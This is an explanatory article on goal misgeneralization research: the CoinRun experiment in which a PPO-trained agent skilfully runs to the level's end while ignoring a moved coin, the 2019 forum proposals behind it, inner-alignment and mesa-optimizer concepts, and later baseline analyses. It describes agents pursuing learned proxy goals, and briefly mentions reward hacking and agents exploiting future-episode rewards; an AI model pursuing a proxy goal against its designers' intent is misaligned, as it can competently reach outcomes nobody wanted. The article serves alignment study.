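# CoinRun and Procgen goal misgeneralization experiments as early-career alignment projects

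## Background: Procgen, reinforcement learning and learned goals

In 2021 a small team of students and newcomers trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a simple platform game that gives a reward only when the player touches a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved the coin, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

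The experiment belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It interests the field because the reward was correct. The team wanted an agent that collects coins and rewarded it only for collecting them, but it learned something else. This can happen because of how the training works and what the game's makers chose to vary between levels.

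### How an agent learns to play CoinRun

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, without anyone labeling the right move. The program acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that tended to come before high rewards more likely.

In CoinRun, the program is a neural network that takes in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image at each time step and chooses one of 15 actions. The character starts at the far left, with saws, moving enemies and deadly chasms between it and the coin. The only reward is 10, for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps, according to Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues' *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

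A single payment at the end of a hundred or so steps leaves it unclear which of those steps deserved the credit. Both the game's makers and the 2021 team dealt with this by using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action. The critic gives one number, $V(s)$, which estimates the reward still to come from the situation $s$ on the screen. Training then goes round a loop:

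1. The current actor plays many copies of the game at once while the program records what happens. In the cheaper of the two standard set-ups this means 64 copies for 256 steps each, or 16,384 steps a round.
2. For each step, the algorithm compares what the critic expected with what followed. The basic quantity is

   $$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

   where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ (0.999 in CoinRun) slightly discounts later rewards. PPO adds up these surprises from step $t$ onwards, with shrinking weights, into an "advantage" $\hat{A}_t$. The advantage is positive if things went better than the critic expected.
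3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also pulls the critic's estimates towards the rewards that really came in.
4. The updated actor goes back to step 1. A run of 25 million steps makes about 1,500 rounds.

PPO's own contribution is a brake on the third step. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability that the updated actor gives to an action, divided by the probability it had when the agent played it. PPO maximizes

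$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was, the algorithm gains nothing by making it even more likely. Clipping matters because the algorithm goes over each batch of recordings several times, which can ruin the actor if changes aren't limited. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though a very bad result on one task pulled the second average down.

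This loop gives a reward of 10 when the character reaches a certain place, and the updates strengthen whatever regularly came before the reward. Nothing in the loop refers to the coin itself. If the character is certain to reach a coin 100 steps away, a well-trained critic should output about 9 (that is, $10 \times 0.999^{100}$), and the output should rise towards 10 as the character approaches. But if the coin always sits against the right-hand wall, approaching the coin also means approaching the wall, so either can serve as the basis for the critic's estimate and the actor's choices.

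### Levels from seeds, and a coin that stays put

OpenAI built CoinRun in 2018 to measure overfitting, in which an agent learns the details of its training levels but little that carries over to others. At the time, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same environments they had trained them on. In its announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI compared this to testing on the training set in supervised learning, a well-known mistake.

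Its remedy was procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ possible seeds. For CoinRun, the program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. A researcher can then train an agent on, say, 500 levels and test it on levels it has not seen. The gap between the training and test scores measures overfitting.

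Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found a big gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Agents trained on only 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. Even after training on 16,000 levels, a small network did slightly worse on new levels (88% against 89%). A deeper network nearly closed the gap with 4,000 training levels, solving 98% of those and 96% of new ones. With unlimited training levels, it solved about 98% of both.

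A year later OpenAI extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on varied levels forces an agent to develop real skill at jumping and dodging, which the coin experiment required.

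Experiments on Procgen also needed little compute, which affected who could run them. The standard training run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), plus 60 hours of ordinary processor time. The suite's easy setting needs 25 million steps, or about 3 GPU-hours. OpenAI also released the code for all the games.

All this variety leaves one thing alone. In CoinRun the generator varies the platforms, the crates and the obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right. The Procgen paper contains a hint of how much this gives away. To find a floor for the scores in each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view of the screen masked out. In CoinRun this blind agent averaged 5 out of a possible 10, which means that it got the coin on about half of the levels without seeing anything at all. In Jumper, where a rabbit has to find a carrot in an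 open world, the floor on the hard setting is 1 out of 10. (The goal's position can't be the whole explanation. Another game, Ninja, also puts its goal at the end of the level and has a floor of 2, presumably because its narrow ledges and bombs punish blind running.)

None of OpenAI's CoinRun tests could have exposed an agent that had simply learned to go right. The test levels were new, but they came from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that sought the coin and an equally skilled one that ran right would have earned the same score. OpenAI also made CoinRun-Platforms, a variant with several coins scattered at random, but it was meant as a harder test of overfitting, and the coins were scattered in training too. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, somebody had to train on the standard levels and then test out of distribution. This means testing on levels that differ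 systematically from the training levels, and moving the coin is about the smallest such change.

### Competent and wrong

If an agent meets an unfamiliar run of obstacles and falls into a chasm or gets stuck behind a crate, it has a capability failure, meaning that it no longer plays competently. If it clears every obstacle but passes the coin halfway along and finishes at the far wall, the failure is goal misgeneralization. The agent has kept its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that coincided with the reward during training. The reward is zero in either case, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone which failure has occurred. Langosco and colleagues at first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure", and they took the present name from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah.

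"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail on new levels. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but diverges from it later. CoinRun meets both conditions, more or less by accident, because its generator varies nearly everything except the coin's position.

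The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could meet both and still learn to go for the coin. Which goal it learns depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the real objective or gives more frequent feedback along the way. "Go right" is plausibly simpler than "find the small round thing and go to it", but that is a guess about a particular network and would need experiments to confirm.

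Researchers separate the two failures because they worry about much stronger systems. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization could be the more dangerous of the two, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that nobody wanted, while an incompetent agent can cause accidents. An agent that runs to a wall in a video game harms no one. Its behavior shows that the failure can happen, but is little evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere or how bad it would be.

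People often confuse goal misgeneralization with reward misspecification, where the designers write a reward that doesn't capture what they want. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, hoping this would bring it to the coin, an agent that ran past the coin would score very well, and the fault would lie in the reward. In the real experiment, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns, which is high under reward misspecification and low under goal misgeneralization. Applying this rule requires knowing what the reward would be in the new situation. This is easy in CoinRun because reaching the coin is rewarded even when the coin is in the middle of a level.

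### Inner alignment and mesa-optimizers

Much of the vocabulary around the experiment comes from a theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer, since it does no searching itself.

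Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if this search found a network that is itself an optimizer, for instance one that considers several plans and picks the best. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results on the training data, not one that the programmers wrote down.

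Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want, and a misspecified reward is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, go just as reliably to the red objects, or fail to reach either. CoinRun has the same structure. The coin corresponds to the door, and the right-hand end of the level corresponds to the colour red.

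Whether the CoinRun agent is a mesa-optimizer is a separate question, and videos of it playing can't settle it. A network that plans a route to the far wall could play the same way as one that relies on reflexes, such as pressing right and jumping at edges. Evan Hubinger made the general point on the podcast AXRP that behaviour alone on the training levels doesn't distinguish a model with an internal objective from one that runs on heuristics, even though the two may act very differently somewhere new. Langosco and colleagues accordingly state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

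Under the strict 2019 definition, researchers can't call the CoinRun result an inner alignment failure without first looking inside the network. A wider use of the term covers any trained system that fails to pursue the objective it was trained on when that objective was correct, and the CoinRun result clearly qualifies. This wider sense is more practical for game experiments, as long as it isn't taken to imply that the system plans or searches.

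### Three programmes for newcomers

The 2021 team met through AI Safety Camp, an online programme of about three months that puts newcomers from varied backgrounds into teams on pre-selected projects. Participants work part-time (at least ten hours a week in the 2023 edition). Later work also involved two other training programmes, MATS and ARENA. MATS is a funded research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, based mainly in Berkeley and London, that pairs fellows with established researchers and accepts technical applicants with no machine learning experience. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for about 30 people who program well in Python and know some of the relevant mathematics. One week covers reinforcement learning.

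## Experiments proposed in 2019 and left for others to run

The 2021 team ran a kind of experiment that others had already proposed publicly. In September 2019 Evan Hubinger, who had introduced the term mesa-optimizer with colleagues earlier that year, posted twice on the forum LessWrong about experiments that might expose a learned proxy goal. Within days Matthew Barnett followed with the rules of a small game. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had written up a similar idea. Hubinger and Shah both invited others to run the experiments.

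### A list free for the taking

Hubinger wrote the first piece, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), during research at OpenAI, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as his mentor. It dates from early September, since a forum comment of 6 September links to it. He listed five experiments, called the list mostly a "brain dump", and expected each one to need a lot more work. He said anyone could take one on without his permission, asked only for credit and news of the results, and offered to talk to people seriously considering it.

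The proposal closest to CoinRun, "Objective unidentifiability", is to train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives would lead to different behavior. The researcher looks for cases where the agent competently pursues a proxy while earning little reward. Hubinger thought this was worth trying because knowing which proxies agents tend to learn would help researchers steer training away from them, and because a clear demonstration would help persuade people that inner alignment is a real problem.

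Another proposed experiment tests where an agent keeps its goal. The researcher includes the agent's latest reward in its observations during training, then falsifies that number at test time. Hubinger explained in the comments that an agent that stores the goal in its weights should keep pursuing the old reward, or do badly on both the old reward and the displayed one. An agent that has learned to look up its goal in its environment should switch to whatever increases the displayed number.

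The remaining three are further from CoinRun:

- Give an agent a way to raise its reward in the *next* episode, and measure how far it uses it.
- Have a language model play games such as chess and work out from its moves what objective, if any, it seems to have.
- Train an agent that predicts rewards, then search for inputs on which its predictions are most wrong.

A commenter questioned whether the first of these was about inner alignment, since an agent that exploits the next episode may be doing just what its training selected for. Hubinger agreed that one could see it as an outer alignment problem, and thought it was an important safety concern either way.

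The comments also cleared up an ambiguity in the term "RL agent". Wei Dai pointed out that people use it both for a program produced by reinforcement learning and for a program that maximizes reward. Hubinger always meant the first. He thought the second usage was confused, because it assumes that training a program with rewards produces a program that tries to get rewards.

### The maze and the green arrow

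On 23 September Hubinger followed up with a fuller plan for the one experiment he most wanted someone to run. He wrote it for readers who knew machine learning but hadn't read the mesa-optimizer paper, and illustrated it with a maze. In training, an agent has to reach the end of small mazes, and a green arrow marks the end. The test maze is larger, and the arrow now sits somewhere else. The agent could then do one of three things:

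1. It gets lost, because it only ever learned to handle small mazes.
2. It finds its way to the end, as intended.
3. It finds its way, just as skilfully, to the arrow.

Nothing in training favours the second outcome over the third. One reader of the post was unsure which behaviour was intended in the large maze, since the arrow could just as well be the goal and the exit the proxy.

The third outcome worried Hubinger most because the agent uses its skills to pursue something its designers never asked for. Langosco and colleagues gave the same reason. Hubinger defined an inner alignment failure as one in which the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

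The plan was to train an agent with a standard method such as PPO, then test it where the candidate goals diverge. Hubinger expected the hard part to be finding the right environment. It needed several plausible proxies, but few enough that a researcher could work out which one the agent had learned. He remarked that the same worry applies to very advanced AI, where there may be too many proxies to test them all. He also wanted the environment to be natural, because if a researcher builds two rewards to be identical in training, it isn't very surprising when the agent follows the wrong one.

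CoinRun only partly meets that last requirement. Nobody designed the game to produce this failure, but a critic could fairly say that the standard levels gave the agent no way to tell whether the goal was to reach the coin or the wall.

Hubinger guessed that agents would favour proxies that are easier to pursue and simpler to specify in terms of what the agent sees. Researchers were still working on that question in 2026, when *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* described an attempt to use agents' training history to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. The agents were trained on one goal object, or on two in sequence.

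Hubinger also expected failures in which the intended result is a side effect to show up before "instrumental" ones, in which the agent produces that result as a means to another goal. His example was a robot whose job is to clean a room. If it learns to sweep as many times as possible, the room gets clean as a side effect, and the robot needs no foresight. If it instead learns the goal of filling its dustpan, it cleans the room in order to fill it. Hubinger thought the instrumental case would be harder to produce because it would take a more forward-looking agent. A commenter found the example confusing, since putting dirt in the dustpan is what makes the room clean. CoinRun looks like the side-effect case, because an agent that runs to the end of the level collects the coin on the way, as long as the coin is there.

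### Why an existing test would not do

DeepMind had already published a test in which the surroundings change after training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) presented a set of environments, none larger than 10 by 10 cells, for studying safety problems one at a time. Each has a reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers want. The researchers call it a specification problem when the two differ, and a robustness problem when the two are the same but the reward is hard to earn.

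*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes lava world, a robustness problem that tests how an agent handles distributional shift. The agent has to reach a goal cell on the far side of a lava lake. It gets 50 points for arriving and loses one point per step, over at most 100 steps. Stepping into the lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode. The agent trains on a single layout, and in the test the safe crossing moves up or down by one cell.

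After training for a million steps each, two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, failed badly on the test layout, averaging −72.5 and −78.5 respectively. An agent that only bumps into a wall for 100 steps scores −100. Some of the trained agents did that, and others ran straight into the lava.

This is the first of Hubinger's outcomes, the lost agent. Lava world could hardly have produced the third, because only the obstacle moves and the goal cell stays where it was, so a competent agent has no rival target to head for. An agent that had learned some other goal would get a low score, as would one that had learned a fixed sequence of moves. Training on one layout also gives the agent little reason to learn a general skill of avoiding lava. Leike and colleagues chose a single layout deliberately, because training on many lava worlds would have made the test layout a familiar case. That makes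 sense for a test of robustness, but a researcher trying to detect a proxy goal needs varied training levels and a goal that moves.

The suite's two categories, specification and robustness, also fit this kind of failure poorly. An agent that competently runs past the coin has a correct reward function, so it would count as a robustness failure, alongside agents that walk into lava. Leike and colleagues thought robustness problems less pressing than specification problems because they are self-correcting: a more robust agent would probably earn more reward, so the agent has an incentive to become more robust. But this assumes that the agent pursues reward, which Hubinger rejected in his reply to Wei Dai. An agent that pursues the green arrow has no such incentive to become better at finding exits.

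Newer systems still struggle with the lava test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave language models text versions of the gridworlds, and the lava test was the hardest of the robustness tasks. The paper attributes one model's failures to unreliable spatial reasoning, which is again incompetence.

### Keys and chests

Barnett's design came a few days after Hubinger's maze and was specific enough to program. The agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it and can carry any number of keys. If it walks into a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up both. Any key fits any chest. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

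With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests. In Barnett's training mazes, keys are scarce and chests plentiful, so the limit is $k$. Each additional key is worth one more reward, and the agent hardly needs to look for chests, since it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. An agent that only seeks keys would therefore do very well. In the test, Barnett reverses the proportions, so the limit becomes $c$ and any key beyond that number is worthless. If the agent has learned to seek keys, it will spend its time collecting keys it can't use.

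Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce but now sometimes does harm. The design also partly addresses Hubinger's worry about rigged environments, because the agent has to use keys to earn any reward in training.

Barnett proposed testing the agent in a maze much larger than any in training, to rule out incompetence. If the agent got around the maze comfortably and collected many keys but opened few chests or none, it was still capable but no longer pursuing the intended goal. For firmer evidence, Barnett suggested writing two more agents by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and checking which of them the trained agent resembles more.

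One commenter pointed out that the experiment might not produce the failure, because an agent that can see the whole maze may learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest. That policy earns full reward in training and still works well in the test. The commenter suggested showing the agent only the 5 by 5 cells around it and giving it a memory. It would then have to explore, and collecting every key it saw would work well in training. Even so, the commenter guessed that the agent would probably open any chest it came across while collecting keys, so the likely failure was neglecting chests, which is less dramatic than ignoring them entirely.

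### What people disputed at the time

Shah discussed the maze plan in the 7 October 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and wrote that he was "very excited" by this line of work. But he disagreed with Hubinger on several points, which he explained at more length in a comment under the post.

He doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments. He thought the agent would probably stay competent if only the arrow's position changed, but would more likely fail completely if the maze also got bigger. He suggested that the network might need a special component for solving logic problems, though CoinRun experiments later showed that an ordinary network can do without one.

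He also wanted an example that would convince machine learning researchers in general, preferably one as complex as Minecraft. The later experiments did little to meet that preference, since Procgen games are far simpler.

Shah doubted that it would be useful to study which proxies agents learn. He argued that there are so many possible objectives that ordinary training will almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, and that knowing which one doesn't help much. Hubinger wanted to know because he hoped to influence which one agents learn. Shah didn't think such a study would be useless, and said it might well turn up something nobody expected, but he rated it below other research.

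Hubinger and Shah disagreed most deeply about whether an agent needs some kind of internal search before it can have an objective that fails to generalize. Hubinger held that it does. Shah replied that learned rules of thumb could carry over to new situations just as well, and that one could still describe the agent's behaviour as if it had a goal. He didn't expect to find a particular part of the network that computes the objective.

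Readers of Barnett's proposal raised the same issue. One called it one of the best designs so far, but warned that if the agent's policy was simple enough, collecting keys might not count as evidence of mesa-optimization. Another asked why that mattered, since the danger comes from skills that generalize when the objective doesn't, whether or not the agent searches internally. The first largely agreed and only wanted to keep the two claims separate. A working demonstration would still be useful, because people would have a concrete agent to disagree about.

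The comparison with hand-written agents, which a reply in the thread offered as an answer, doesn't settle this because it also relies on behaviour alone.

On 23 June 2021, 21 months after Hubinger posted the maze proposal, jbkjr and Langosco published *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, which provided concrete agents. Hubinger and Shah both commented on it.

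## The CoinRun project at AI Safety Camp, 2021

The June 2021 post described a project from that year's AI Safety Camp, which ran online for four months with six teams. According to the camp's summary, one team was Jack Koch (who posts as jbkjr), James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, who had the idea for the CoinRun test, was on a different team.

### The team and the idea

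According to the contribution statement in Langosco and colleagues' paper, Koch and Langosco each independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Sharkey suggested using Procgen and conceived the CoinRun test. Pfau and Langosco modified the games.

Sharkey probably thought of CoinRun because his own team was already working with it. He, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick wanted to know what the neurons in a CoinRun agent respond to. For an image classifier, researchers can compute an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. This only partly works for a game agent, because a neuron's activity later in a level also depends on how the game responds to the agent's moves, and the usual method can't work backward through the game. Sharkey's team therefore trained a second network to imitate CoinRun, then searched the imitation for stretches of play that raised or lowered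 a chosen output of the agent.

His suggestion solved what Hubinger had expected to be the hardest problem, finding a natural environment with only a few plausible proxies. CoinRun's standard levels already placed the coin at the right-hand wall, so the team could train on them unchanged and alter only the test levels.

Shah and Hubinger, two of the people who had called for such experiments in 2019, gave guidance and feedback throughout the project. Chiswick helped adapt the training code, which built on a public implementation by Hojoon Lee, and Adam Gleave and Edouard Harris commented on the write-up. AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the work.

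The team wanted an example like the one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an OpenAI agent had learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. That agent became a standard illustration of a badly chosen reward. jbkjr and Langosco hoped their agents would similarly illustrate the inner alignment problem and convince machine learning researchers outside the alignment community that it exists. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda said he thought the CoastRunners clip had worked because it was funny and easy to share. He advised the team to cut their own videos down to clips of a few seconds.

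### Moving the coin

The experiment went as follows:

1. Generate 100,000 standard levels of CoinRun, with the coin at the far right, on Procgen's hard setting.
2. Train a network on these levels with PPO for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level.
3. Change the generator so that it puts the coin in a random place that the character can reach. Leave the obstacles, the controls and the reward as they were.
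4. Run the trained agent on the new levels, with no further training, and record what happens.

The coin is always reachable, so an impossible level can't explain a miss. However, the network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, and the screen shows only part of the level. Once the coin is off the screen, the agent has no record of it. Failing to go back for a coin far behind it is therefore weak evidence about the agent's goal, much weaker than failing to go for a coin in plain view.

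On the test levels, the agent generally continued to the end, sometimes running or jumping into the coin on the way but often missing it. The team repeated the training from different random starting points, and the conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper reports consistent behaviour across ten of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual network.

The team also tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published. It behaved the same way, so a quirk in the team's own training code is unlikely to have been the cause. Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with the tools for studying that agent, pointed out in the comments that it had been trained on OpenAI's original CoinRun, which draws grey squares in the top left corner of the screen. The team's test levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't draw them, so the agent faced two changes at once.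 It evidently still played well without the squares, but the test was slightly less clean than the team had thought.

Reaching the wall without the coin doesn't end the level, so the agent stays there until time runs out. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. In the randomly selected recordings on their page *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and times out with a reward of zero.

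For comparison, Langosco and colleagues' conference slides include an agent that lost its skills when they changed the contrast of the images it sees but left its goal the same. They class this as a capability failure.

Behaviour on these levels doesn't reveal exactly which proxy the agent learned. The 2021 post describes the proxy as reaching the far right end of the level, while the 2022 paper calls it "move right". An agent could also be heading for a tall wall that faces left. Langosco and colleagues thought that finding at least one plausible proxy that fits was enough to show the failure. They tried to tell the candidates apart with other tests on the actor and the critic.

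### Counting the outcomes

The team sorted the outcomes like this:

| What the agent does | Reward | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the coin | 10 | Success |
| Dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end | 0 | Capability failure |
| Misses the coin and reaches the end | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |

Only the character's position can distinguish the last two outcomes, because an agent stuck behind a crate and one waiting at the far wall both run out of time.

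The two failure rates also come from different sets of levels. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on the test levels, where its position is random, so the rates don't have to sum to any particular total. The 2021 post gave a different impression, because it said that the team had deployed the agents on the random-coin levels and then listed both outcomes.

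An agent that isn't pursuing the coin will still get it on many levels. A CoinRun level is a long strip that the character crosses from left to right, so a coin at a random reachable spot will often be on or near its path. If a researcher reported only that the agent got the coin on half of the levels, readers might conclude that it pursued the coin half the time, when it might never have done so.

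As a baseline, the team calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would run into it. Suppose such a policy touches the coin on 50 levels out of 100. If the trained agent also gets 50 coins, seeing the coin has made no difference to its success. If it gets 60, the baseline doesn't account for the extra 10.

The comparison with this baseline is a little less clear-cut than the videos. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than the baseline. The agent may have taken some notice of the coin, but deaths could also explain some or all of the gap, because a level on which the agent dies before reaching the end doesn't count as goal misgeneralization. Whether they do depends on how the team handled deaths in the baseline, and the baseline's description covers only how often the policy would capture the coin.

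### A few misplaced coins

The team then tested how stable the failure was. They trained several agents, varying the chance that a training level had a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%, and tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins. All but the 0% agent had already seen such levels in training, so the comparison shows how many counterexamples it takes to change the learned behaviour, but is weaker evidence of how an agent handles something entirely new.

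Goal misgeneralization was already far less common when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and it fell further as that share rose. Langosco and colleagues published these results in a chart and don't give the percentages in the text. Adam Shimi, who commented on the 2021 post, read the chart as showing that 2% cut the failure rate to a third.

With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The incentive that they create is tiny. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end misses the coin on 45% of the random levels. By learning to pursue the coin it could then gain at most

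$$0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.009$$

or about 0.9% of the maximum average reward. That such a small gain changes the behaviour so much may have to do with how PPO works. Late in training, the critic predicts the rewards on ordinary levels well, so these levels produce little surprise and small updates. A coin that turns up halfway through a level brings an unexpected 10 points, and the algorithm strengthens the actions that led to it. The rare levels could then have an influence out of proportion to their number. Nobody on the team tested this explanation, but it fits the result.

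An early version of the paper compared the agent's situation with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher watches an agent and tries to infer what reward it is pursuing. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and watching the agent in other environments can narrow them down. Similarly, the CoinRun training data fit several goals, and a few levels with the coin elsewhere can narrow those down. To use this remedy, somebody must first suspect that the coin's position matters.

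Shimi also noticed a trend in the 2021 chart that the team hadn't explained: capability failures became more frequent as more coins were randomly placed. He guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that it should do something more complicated than go right, before it's competent enough to do it, and wondered how to test this experimentally. No one from the team answered in the thread, and the 2022 paper's account of the sweep doesn't address the question.

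Other explanations are possible. If every agent was trained for the same 200 million steps, the agents with more randomly placed coins may have been less fully trained, because looking for a coin is harder to learn than running in one direction. An agent that goes after coins also takes different routes, some of them more dangerous. The results could also depend on how outcomes were counted. If an agent keeps jumping below a coin on a high ledge until time runs out, it counts as stuck, although it has the right goal. If it had given up and run to the end, the same level would have counted as goal misgeneralization. Choosing between these explanations would require separate counts of deaths and time-outs, and agents trained for longer.

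Shimi also suggested that the number of counterexamples needed to change the learned goal might depend on how much simpler the proxy is than the real goal, with fewer needed when the difference is small. CoinRun seemed to him not to fit this idea well, because going right looks much simpler than finding a coin, yet 2% counterexamples made a large difference.

### From preprint to conference paper

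The first version of the paper appeared as a preprint in May 2021 and used the older term "objective robustness". A workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, also accepted it. The forum post followed on 23 June and listed Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le and Sharkey as collaborators.

In the comments, Hilton had "no doubt" that the end of the level, not the coin, best described what the agent was trying to reach. Shah was glad that someone had finally run the experiments. He liked the CoinRun example best because it shows particularly clearly that an agent's skills can generalize when its objective doesn't. Both were friendly readers, and Shah had advised the project. Convincing the wider field was harder and required getting the paper through peer review at a main conference.

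A year later, in July 2022, Langosco and colleagues presented the paper at ICML under the title that uses "goal misgeneralization". David Krueger of the University of Cambridge had joined the author list, and Le was no longer on it. Langosco, Koch and Sharkey shared equal credit. Langosco was now listed at Cambridge, Sharkey at Tübingen and Pfau at Edinburgh, while Koch had no affiliation listed. An early version of the paper had already cited Krueger's work on helping models generalize by training them across varied environments.

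The 2022 conference paper was also more ambitious than the camp project, because it formally defined "objective". In 2021 the team had used the word informally, for whatever goal best makes sense of the agent's behaviour, and had left a formal definition outside the project's scope. The paper's definition builds on a method by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and others for judging whether a system acts like a goal-directed agent. Orseau is also an author on the final version.

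The final version describes one contribution more modestly. The conference paper listed a demonstration that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue", even when capability failures are rare. The final version says only that the authors "experimentally showcase" goal misgeneralization, which suits the evidence better.

### How many coins an indifferent runner collects

The clearest published numbers for the standard agent come from a later group, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*. To compare it with their own method for getting agents to pursue the coin, they trained a standard agent as the 2021 team had, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin on 59.13% of them.

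The agent collected the coin more often than not. To check whether this contradicted the claim that it ignores the coin, Armstrong and colleagues built a baseline agent that knows nothing about the game and switches at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right. This baseline agent got the coin on 55.50% of the levels.

The trained agent collected the coin in about 29,565 levels and the baseline in about 27,750, a difference of 1,815. With this many levels, the random choice of levels would typically shift the gap by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the 3.63-point gap is real for these two agents, though another training run might give a somewhat different figure. Inferring the trained agent's interest in the coin from this gap requires knowing what an indifferent agent would have scored.

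Take the baseline at face value for a moment. Suppose the trained agent goes for the coin on a share $p$ of the levels and always gets it there, and on all other levels does exactly as well as the baseline. If $b$ is the baseline's success rate and $c$ is the trained agent's, then

$$c = b + (1 - b)\,p, \qquad p = \frac{c - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.5913 - 0.5550}{0.4450} \approx 0.08$$

On these assumptions the agent would be pursuing the coin on about 8% of the levels. That is a long way from 59%.

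Even 8% may be too high, because the baseline differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any tendency to seek coins. The baseline runs into monsters and lava and gets stuck, while an agent that avoids these problems gets further and passes more coins, whether or not it seeks them. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly account for the whole difference. But the bias could also go the other way. An agent that jumps at random may hit coins that a skilled agent would jump over. A skilled agent that doesn't seek coins would then score below 55.50%, and more of the trained agent's successes would need explaining.

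The invisible coin is the better baseline for this reason, at least if the policy behind it has the same skills as the trained agent. Hiding the coin then removes the policy's tendency to go for it without affecting how it runs and jumps. The two baselines aren't interchangeable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper's chart. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the earlier team had used a different baseline, and considered the new way of scoring reasonable. The 59.13% and 55.50% can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the 2021 sweep.

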